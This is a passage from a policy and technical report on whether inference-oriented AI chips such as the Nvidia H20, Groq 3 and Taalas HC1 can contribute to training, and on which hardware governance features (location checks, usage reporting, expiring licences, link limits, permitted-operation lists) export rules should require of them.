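| Qwen-CUA | 256 GPUs | 256 GPUs | 50% |

The true imbalance can be greater, because the update chips may sit idle while they wait for rollouts. *Olmo 3* estimates that generation used about 14 times as much computing time as updates for the smaller model and five times as much for the larger one. (The larger model's update chips waited 75% of the time, which would give a ratio of 10 instead of five, so that estimate may rest on a different idle rate.)

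Generation accounts for a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the chips. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every generated token. It occupies most of the chips because decode uses their arithmetic units poorly. TPP is therefore a poor measure of how much a chip can contribute to this stage.

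How much this matters for training as a whole depends on the size of the reinforcement learning stage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run by the American developer Reflection that used about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips over four weeks, or up to 7.1 million chip-hours, to produce more than 100 million rollouts. Reflection had previously trained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens, with 23.4 billion weights active for each. At six operations per active weight for each token, that earlier training required about 3.3 trillion trillion operations. Even if GB300s reached only a fifth of their usual 16-bit peak, it would have taken about 1.9 million chip-hours.

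By this rough estimate, reinforcement learning used more than three times as much chip time as the initial training. If generation occupied two thirds of the chips during reinforcement learning, as it did for Instella-MoE, it would account for about half the chip time of both stages combined. Generation's share would be much smaller for a developer that did little reinforcement learning.

### One training run on two kinds of chip

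*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) split the two stages between different Nvidia chips, using H20s to generate and H800s to update. The H800s it used perform 756 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 12,096, and have 2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That is about five times the arithmetic speed of an H20 but half the memory bandwidth.

The researchers assumed rental prices of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20. At those prices, the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 at generation, and the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient as the H20 at updates. The next table uses their measurements for a model with 14 billion weights, assuming that the developer trains on every generated token, with the cost of using only H800s set to 100.

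| Chips | Cost of generation | Cost of updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only H800s | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Only H20s | 29 | 70 | 99 |
| H20s generate, H800s update | 29 | 22 | 51 |

Halving the cost should almost double the output for a given budget. In full runs with this model, the mixed system processed 1.5 times as many tokens as H800s alone and 2.3 times as many as H20s alone. The gain over H800s alone fell short of the ideal partly because the slow network between the two groups delayed updates. H20s alone did worse than expected from the table because updates did not scale well across so many of them.

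In this example, 3A090 covers every chip in the update pool and none in the generation pool. In a cluster with 24 chips of each kind, the H20s supply 16% of the TPP but two thirds of the memory bandwidth.

The same division would reduce the number of controlled chips in a run like Olmo 3's. If each server had eight H100s, the larger model used 160 chips for generation and 64 for updates. About 134 H20s would match the memory bandwidth of the 160 generation chips, so the developer would need only 64 controlled chips instead of 224. It would need more H20s if the batches were large enough that arithmetic speed, rather than memory bandwidth, limited generation.

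A developer could also mix several kinds of chip in the generation pool. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) studies how to assign rollouts to chips that differ in speed, memory bandwidth and price. This is difficult partly because nobody knows in advance how long each rollout will be.

The threshold still has some effect, because a developer without controlled chips has to make updates on slow ones. Yan and colleagues' results for clusters of H20s alone show that this is possible, though these clusters trained at only 36% to 44% of the speed of the mixed system on the same budget.

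### Why the generation pool needs new weights

After each update, the chips that generate rollouts are still running a slightly outdated model. If the model has just learned to solve a certain kind of equation, its earlier failed attempts are less useful for deciding what to change next. *Jet-RL* (2026) describes sending the new weights to the generation chips after every step to keep their model current.

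Developers often accept a short delay. Qwen-CUA's system lets the generation pool fall up to four updates behind. The system in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lets a rollout begin under one version of the model and finish under the next. It recalculates the key-value cache when the new weights arrive, because the old cache came from the old model.

For a model with 14 billion 16-bit weights, each weight refresh sends 28 GB. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the link between the H20s and H800s carried 1.5 GB/s, so one copy would take about 19 seconds. Refreshing weights took 13.5% of the total time in the mixed system, compared with 1.9% when all the chips were H800s. A faster network would shorten the refreshes.

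Groq's chips could in principle receive new weights in the same way, since SRAM is writable, but HC1 could not. Qwen-CUA's run made 1,000 updates in about five days, or one every seven minutes. If Taalas needs two months to make a chip with new weights, a run at that pace would make around 12,000 more updates before the chip arrived.

### Small adapters on a fixed model

A developer can change a fixed model's behaviour by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the original ones. A common design, LoRA, calculates each layer's output as:

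output = XW + α(XA)B

X is the layer's input, W is the large matrix of original weights, and α sets the strength of the adapter. A and B are narrow matrices that the developer can train without changing W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million weights. If A and B are each 16 numbers wide, the adapter adds 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many.

Kumaresan built this for Apple's engine by keeping W inside the compiled program and supplying A and B as inputs, so software could switch adapters without recompiling. It is an early demonstration that was not yet part of the full system for running a model. Taalas reportedly supports LoRA adapters on HC1 too, but this needs checking against the company's documentation.

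Adapters of that width on all the large matrices in Llama 3.1 8B would contain about 42 million weights, or 84 MB at 16 bits. A chip like HC1 could generate rollouts with the latest adapter while GPUs trained the next one, and loading each new adapter would be quick.

The GPUs would need to imitate HC1's compressed weights closely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* points out that the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens during generation must match those the training system calculates. Small differences cause problems even when two programs run the same model. Instella-MoE's developers had to record which experts processed each token during generation and use the same ones during training.

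An adapter also leaves nearly all of the original model unchanged. It may improve performance on a narrow task, but it is unlikely to turn an 8-billion-weight model into a leading one.

### Synthetic data, distillation and evaluation

Inference-only chips can contribute to training by generating data with a model that does not itself change. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer can run the teacher on inference chips, save its answers and train the student later on other hardware. Synthetic data works similarly, except that the developer may filter the answers before training, for example by keeping only computer programs that pass their tests.

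Chips with fixed weights could do this work quickly. At Taalas's claimed speed, 1,000 HC1s would take about 16 days to produce 23.8 trillion tokens, as many as Reflection used for Beam's initial training. However, text from an 8-billion-weight model would do little to improve a much stronger model unless a reliable filter could pick out the few answers worth learning from. The same hardware would be far more useful with a better model built in.

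Evaluation is also mostly inference. A fixed chip can't run each new version of a model being tested, because that requires the latest weights. But another model often grades the answers, and developers usually keep that model unchanged during a run so that the scores stay comparable. A fixed chip would be well suited to running the grading model.

Somala argues that these uses can reinforce each other. A reasoning model produces training data for a better base model, which becomes a better reasoning model and produces better data. Inference chips could also run AI systems that design experiments, although other chips would still have to do any training. The argument is plausible but not based on measurements, and the gains could shrink with each round if the models mostly repeated information they had been trained on.

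### The claim that Tencent trained on H20s

In April 2025, the Institute for Progress alleged that Tencent was already running H20s at a site where it had trained a large model, and that this very likely broke US rules. The allegation rests on the supercomputer control, which sets a limit of 200 petaflops of single-precision (32-bit) performance within 41,600 cubic feet.

The evidence is weaker than the summary suggests. In the appendix, the Institute bases the claim on published instructions from Tencent that mention H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model, and on an outside analysis of how Tencent trained it. The Institute acknowledges that the instructions cover only fine-tuning, a much smaller job than the initial training. Tencent could have done most of the training on other chips.

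The Institute then estimates how long training would have taken on a cluster just below the limit. It puts the size of that cluster at about 2,700 H20s, based on their TF32 speed. Training Hunyuan-Large reportedly took 3.5 trillion trillion operations. At 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, 2,700 H20s would need 101 days at full speed, or roughly four to eight months at realistic efficiencies. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months, so the Institute infers that Tencent probably used a larger cluster.

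A footnote in the same analysis gives a shorter range of 67 to 151 days. Those figures match a cluster of about 4,550 H20s, the limit if regulators count ordinary 32-bit arithmetic instead of TF32. At 67 days, Tencent could have stayed within the rules and finished only slightly later than DeepSeek did. Both ranges estimate how long a legal cluster would have taken, not how long Tencent actually took.

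The choice of format also affects the Institute's claim that DeepSeek's own cluster of 2,048 H800s probably broke the same rule. By commonly quoted specifications, that cluster had about 1,000 petaflops in TF32 but only 137 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

The volume limit is less of a problem for the Institute's case. At the density the Institute assumes, even 4,550 H20s would take up only about 25,700 cubic feet, including aisles.

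The Institute later added in a note that the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violated the supercomputer restrictions. Nvidia's filing described a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, not a finding that Tencent had built one. The allegation is therefore plausible but unproven. The evidence that H20s can train models is much clearer, since Yan and colleagues used them for updates as well as generation.

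The supercomputer limit would also do little to stop a company from using H20s to generate rollouts. If the company put 2,500 H20s at each of four sites, every site would stay below 200 petaflops, even in TF32. The sites would only need to receive new weights and send back text and scores, whereas chips that update a model together have to exchange gradients at every step.

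## Whether inference chips need governance features

A limit on the size of one site does little when a company can spread its H20 chips over four sites. Governance features are part of the chip, so they would go wherever it goes. The main proposals are location verification, usage reporting, licences that expire, limits on links between chips, and lists of permitted operations.

Most of these features need an identity key and protected firmware. The identity key is a secret number that the factory stores in each chip and that nobody should be able to read out. The chip signs messages with this key to prove that it sent them. Protected firmware is software that starts and runs the chip and that the owner cannot replace. Some features also need a counter or a clock.

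Two surveys rate how close the proposals are to working. Ansari uses four levels, from deployable now to speculative. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate feasibility as high, medium or low and estimate how many years of development each would need. These ratings are based on expert judgement rather than tests.

| Feature | What the chip needs | Published rating | What exists now |
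|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Identity key, protected firmware, network connection | Near-term in software, needs research to resist tampering (Ansari) | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence |
| Usage reporting | Identity key, protected counter | Needs research (Ansari) | Debugging counters on GPUs, cloud billing records |
| Expiring licences | The licensing authority's public key, random number source, counter or clock | Needs research (Ansari) | An Intel product that unlocks paid features |
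| Link limits | A fixed list of partner chips, or special network equipment outside the chip | Speculative on the chip, near-term outside it (Ansari) | Ordinary network equipment, which would need changes |
| Operation lists | Protected firmware that runs only signed code | Permitted list medium, 2–5 years; forbidden list low, 2–15 years (Scher and Thiergart) | Proposals only |

None of these parts depends on how a chip stores a model. Groq 3 keeps its weights in SRAM and HC1 has them in its wiring, but either could hold a key. On HC1, the factory would have to set the key in fuses on each chip, because the metal layers are identical on every chip with the same model. Taalas could develop the security circuits only once by putting them in the part of the design that does not change between models. It is unclear whether either chip has an identity key today.

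### Location verification

The most practical way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,500 kilometres, so the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays.

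Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on Nvidia's H100. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The weak point is the chip's cryptographic key because, as Scher and Thiergart note, anyone who extracts it can make another device answer in the chip's place.

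Nvidia already has a related product, a free tool called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips must use the tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties.

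According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin families, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin have cryptographic attestation, which proves that a component is genuine. The H20 is a Hopper chip, so its reports would be easier to fake. The H100 is also a Hopper chip, and the demonstration on it suggests that the limitation comes more from Nvidia's tool than from the hardware. It is unclear whether Vera Rubin support includes the Groq 3 chips that Nvidia sells alongside it.

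The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits", and gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who expects an audit can move chips beforehand. But the wording helps designers whose chips lack an identity key. If the Commerce Department accepted audits for HC1, Taalas could comply without changing the chip.

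Industry statements conflict on whether remote checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, but the company's own tool makes it believable. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that remote signals were also the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

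A location check is as useful on an inference chip as on any other, because a smuggled chip can serve users in China whether or not it can train models. But the check does not identify the user. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company. It also calls timing methods complex and often unreliable for finding a precise position. That criticism is fair for a system that must find a particular building, but export enforcement often needs only the country.

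### Usage reporting

A usage report shows how much work a chip has done. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power and traffic over its links. However, Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so a hostile owner might falsify the totals. A stronger design would pass all the chip's traffic through a separate security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. Nobody has yet published how much this would slow the chip.

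Cloud companies can report chip-hours, network layout and power use without new hardware, because they already record them for billing. Ansari rates this reporting as deployable now. It does not cover chips that a company runs on its own premises.

On a GPU, an operation count measures the scale of the work but not its purpose. Software can sometimes infer the purpose from power use and network traffic. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody in those tests was trying to disguise the training. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training normally keeps 40% of a chip's arithmetic units busy and inference 20%, so an operator could make training look like a chatbot service by running it at half speed. No such signal would distinguish rollouts for reinforcement learning from answers to customers, because the chip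 does the same work for both.

An operation count from HC1 would be more informative because the chip runs only one model. Each token takes about 16 billion operations, so a regulator who saw a total of 16 quadrillion would know that the chip had processed about a million tokens, but not what the text was about.

An operator could monitor content by running a small classifier beside the main model to flag prohibited requests. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would add less than 10% to the cost of inference and take one or two years to develop for use under a treaty. The HC1 chip cannot run a second model, so the classifier would have to run on the server.

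### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence works only while an authority keeps renewing its permission. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip generates a new random number, and the authority returns it with a signature and an allowance of operations. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory and counts the allowance down as it works. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip needs no clock because each licence expires when its allowance runs out.

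The design repeats this circuit up to 10,000 times across the chip so that an attacker cannot disable it at a single point. Each copy takes fewer than 40,000 transistors. The total of 400 million would be 0.5% of the H100's transistors and about 0.75% of HC1's, so even a small designer's chip would have room for the circuits. Development is the larger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years, plus another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If operators replaced HC1s every year, that second period could be much shorter for HC1s.

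Another version would cut a GPU to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expires. That may be too lenient for inference. An H20 at 1% of its 8-bit arithmetic speed could perform 2.96 trillion operations per second. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 billion operations per token, so the chip could generate up to 21 tokens per second for one user, compared with 57 normally. It would lose nearly all its capacity for large batches and long prompts, but a person could still hold a conversation with the model. To prevent that, the licence would have to restrict memory bandwidth too. An HC1 running at 1% of its claimed speed would produce 170 tokens per second, faster than anyone can read, so it would have to stop completely when its licence expired.

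An expiring licence would give HC1 a safeguard it lacks. If researchers discovered that the chip's model gave useful help with weapons, Taalas could not correct the weights. A cooperative operator could filter the model's answers or unplug the card, but if the operator refused, the licence might be the only way to stop the chip remotely.

The political objections to operating licences for chips are serious, because whoever issues the licences can switch off other countries' computers. The Chip Security Act avoids the issue with a clause, quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or other mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. Infobae reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, which would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before connecting.

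### Limits on links between chips

Link limits would allow chips to communicate quickly within a small group, called a pod, but only slowly with chips outside it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, five of which include some restriction of this kind.

The idea depends on a very large difference in traffic. Scher and Thiergart calculate it for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on pods of 128 H100s. During training, each pod works on different text and then combines its gradients with those of the other pods. At 16 bits each, the gradients take up about 810 GB, and each step lasts 6.2 seconds:

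810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds = 131 GB/s in each direction

During inference, only tokens have to enter and leave the pod. In Meta's tests, 16 GPUs read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, so 128 would read about 40,000. Each token is one of 128,000 possibilities, which fits in 17 bits:

40,000 tokens × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference. The gap narrows if developers reduce communication during training. Researchers have compressed gradients more than 100-fold in one experiment, and in others they have combined gradients only once every 100 or more steps. Scher and Thiergart multiply the two savings, which they admit is rough, to get training traffic of 13.1 MB/s.

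| Traffic or limit | Rate in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s per pod |
| Limit that BIS once raised for comment | 1 GB/s |
| Training with both savings | 13.1 MB/s per pod |
| Scher and Thiergart's example limit | 125 KB/s per pod |
| Reading prompts | 85 KB/s per pod |
| Generating answers | 17 KB/s per pod |

With both savings, training would take about 100 times as long under the 125 KB/s limit as without it. A limit of 1 GB/s, the figure Ansari reports from an earlier BIS request for comment, would not slow that training, because a single link at that speed could carry 76 times the necessary traffic.

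A developer could also divide the model's layers among the pods. The pods would then exchange intermediate results for each token instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart find that 125 KB/s would allow only 12.5 tokens per second for a model suited to this method. Meta's training run processed 2.6 million tokens per second, so a hundredfold improvement would still leave training about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

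These margins may not last, because another hundredfold reduction in gradient traffic would bring training close to the limit. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Regulators could respond by lowering the limit, because tokens also compress well.

Enforcement would be intrusive because inspectors would need cameras, surprise visits and control over the supply of network cables. A hidden radio link at 500 megabits per second, which 5G phones can reach, would carry 500 times the limit, so each pod might need a metal enclosure to block signals. Loading Llama 3.1 405B through the slow link would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that occasionally permits fast transfers, such as once every 48 hours. Services that generate images or video might need a separate arrangement.

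The calculation also assumes that each pod handles both prefill and decode. If an operator ran them in separate pods, the 2.7 GB cache for an 8,192-token conversation with a model like Llama 3 70B would take six hours to cross a 125 KB/s link, so the prefill and decode chips would have to share a pod.

SRAM chips need pods with more chips because each chip has little memory. A pod of 128 Groq 3 chips holds about 66 GB, which is too little for a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights. Serving a model with 671 billion weights takes about 1,311 chips, and regulators might hesitate to approve a pod of that size. But those 1,311 chips hold only 671 GB, while 128 H100s hold more than 10,000 GB. At 16 bytes per weight, the 1,311-chip Groq pod has enough memory to train a model with about 42 billion weights, while the H100 pod has enough for about 640 billion. A limit on a pod's total memory would be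 fairer to the two designs than a limit on the number of chips.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that link limits would not stop developers from generating training data. The limits would hinder reinforcement learning more, because the chips generating the data need updated weights. For a model with 14 billion 16-bit weights, each update is 28 GB and would take 2.6 days over the slow link, which is too long for a system that updates every seven minutes. An 84 MB adapter would arrive in about 11 minutes, so a developer who trained only adapters could continue with modest delays. Link limits would therefore obstruct full reinforcement learning across pods but not synthetic data generation, distillation or the training of small adapters.

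The limits are easier to impose on network equipment than on chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the network equipment version as highly feasible within one or two years, and chips with built-in partner lists as moderately feasible within three to five years. The equipment version works with any chip, including ones with no security features. It is also easier to reverse, since a government that left the agreement could change the cables.

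### Lists of permitted operations

Protected firmware could restrict a chip to code that an authority has signed. With a list of permitted uses, the authority might approve "inference with this model on this server" and issue the code for it. A list of forbidden operations would block the steps that only training needs. Scher and Thiergart are much more optimistic about listing permitted uses, and say that blocking forbidden operations may be impossible because training's backward pass is so similar to other arithmetic.

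In experiments on Apple's Neural Engine, researchers built the missing backward pass from forward operations. The same method could get around a firmware rule that blocked named training functions on an H20.

Scher and Thiergart also consider chips that manufacturers would deliberately make bad at training, and rate them as medium, at one to four years. They say today's inference chips do not generally qualify, citing a blog post that describes training on Amazon's Inferentia. Some designs run operations in a fixed order and lack the operations needed for the backward pass, but a skilled adversary could run the missing steps on other chips or approximate them. That risk may be acceptable under domestic rules, since most companies obey the law and employees can report those that do not, but it is much less acceptable between rival governments.

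### A chip that can run only one approved model

HC1's metal wiring restricts it to one model, much as a permitted list in firmware would, but without a firmware check that someone could defeat. If a regulator had approved that model, the chip might seem to need no further governance.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) divides verification into checks on a chip's location, its user and its use. HC1's wiring only partly settles how the chip is used, because it fixes which model runs but not which tasks it performs. If the chip accepts adapters, as Taalas reportedly intends, the owner can change the model's behaviour after approval. The chip's outputs can also be used to train other models, wherever those run.

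Approval would also have to come before manufacture, because an HC1 would keep running its model even after approval was withdrawn, until the chip broke or somebody removed it. By contrast, an authority could delete a model from a GPU's permitted list overnight.

A fixed design should make it fairly easy to check that a finished chip holds the approved model. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who examine chip designs and test random samples from the factory. For HC1, inspectors could also enter a set of prompts and compare the outputs with those of the approved, compressed weights. Verifying the model does not replace checks on who has the chips and how many they have.

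### The case for exempting inference chips

The best argument for an exemption is that it would encourage safer hardware. If chips that cannot practically train were exempt from the duties that apply to GPUs, designers would have a commercial reason to remove the ability to train. Scher and Thiergart see such chips as a way to keep the benefits of AI while an agreement restricts dangerous development. Their support assumes that the danger comes from training and not from inference, and it concerns future chips that resist misuse by design, not everything that companies now sell for inference.

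Another argument against requiring governance features is their cost. If the security work for a new design cost a hypothetical $10 million, it would add $10 per chip for a company that sold a million chips and $1,000 per chip for one that sold 10,000. The requirement could therefore protect Nvidia from smaller competitors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns more broadly that mandatory security mechanisms could hold back American AI development. But the cost depends on the feature, since software location checks and audits are fairly cheap and a tamper-proof security processor is not.

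An exemption based on how a company markets its chips would be easy to abuse. A seller could, with some justification, call the H20 an inference chip, even though it can train models. Chips with writable weights can also contribute a great deal to reinforcement learning just by generating rollouts. The case for an exemption is much stronger for HC1, whose hardware apparently rules out training.

### The case for covering every data-centre accelerator

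Supporters of full coverage can answer that running a capable model on a large scale is consequential in itself, even without any training. At their claimed speed, 1,000 HC1s could run 340,000 copies of a model at once, each generating 50 tokens per second. Llama 3.1 8B might produce a great deal of spam at that scale, but the consequences would be far more serious with a model that could find software flaws or plan a fraud.

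Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control, which supports this position. They apply this principle to all types of AI accelerator but do not specify a threshold. An agreement that restricted inference would therefore have to cover inference chips. If the agreement restricted only training, the principle would leave out chips that could not help anyone violate it, so the principle does not always require full coverage. For chips without built-in security, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest external checks on power and network traffic, but consider it an open question whether these would always work.

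Exempt chips may also attract buyers, as the H20 did once Chinese companies had a reasoning model to run on it. An exemption therefore probably matters most when the chip also performs well on the workloads buyers want to run.

Full coverage has a practical limit. Scher and Thiergart doubt that governments could bring consumer hardware under control if a dangerous model ran on it. Tracking every HC1 would not keep Llama 3.1 8B from anyone with a gaming card. Tracking would be more useful if the chip held a model too large for a home computer.

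### The case for graduated duties

A graduated system would require a secure identity and location checks for all data-centre accelerators, but usage reporting and link limits only for chips that can train. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommends a similar approach to a different problem, the security of chip production, with the level of assurance based on how critical a chip is.

The basic duties could benefit the companies that comply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that location reports let owners prove their chips have not gone to restricted buyers, which could reduce other paperwork. The stronger duties would apply where they are most useful, since link limits achieve almost nothing on a chip that cannot train.

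It is hard to decide which chips can train models. A chip needs writable weights to do so, which an engineer can check, but writable weights are not enough. One Groq 3 chip can hardly train anything, while about 2,200 connected ones could hold the 1,120 GB needed to train a model with 70 billion weights. It would make sense to apply the stronger duties to Groq 3 according to cluster size, because a large cluster makes training possible. The operator would then bear most of the cost instead of the chip's designer.

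The table shows how each of the three positions applies to an H20, a Groq 3 and an HC1, assuming that the exemption depends on what the hardware can do, not on how it is marketed.

| Position | Nvidia H20 | Groq 3 | Taalas HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for chips that cannot train | Not exempt | Probably not exempt, since its weights are writable | Exempt |
| Full coverage | All the required features | All the required features, with pods suited to SRAM | Location, usage reporting and perhaps a licence |
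| Graduated duties | Location, usage reporting and link limits | Location for every chip, stronger duties for large clusters | Secure identity and location only |

Graduated duties seem the most sensible of the three options for these chips, because they would keep track of HC1s without requiring controls that would do nothing. But they would need a better coverage definition than the Chip Security Act's. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill as introduced follows 3A090 and 4A090. Groq 3 and very probably HC1 would therefore need a location check, but the H20, the best suited of the three chips to training, would not.
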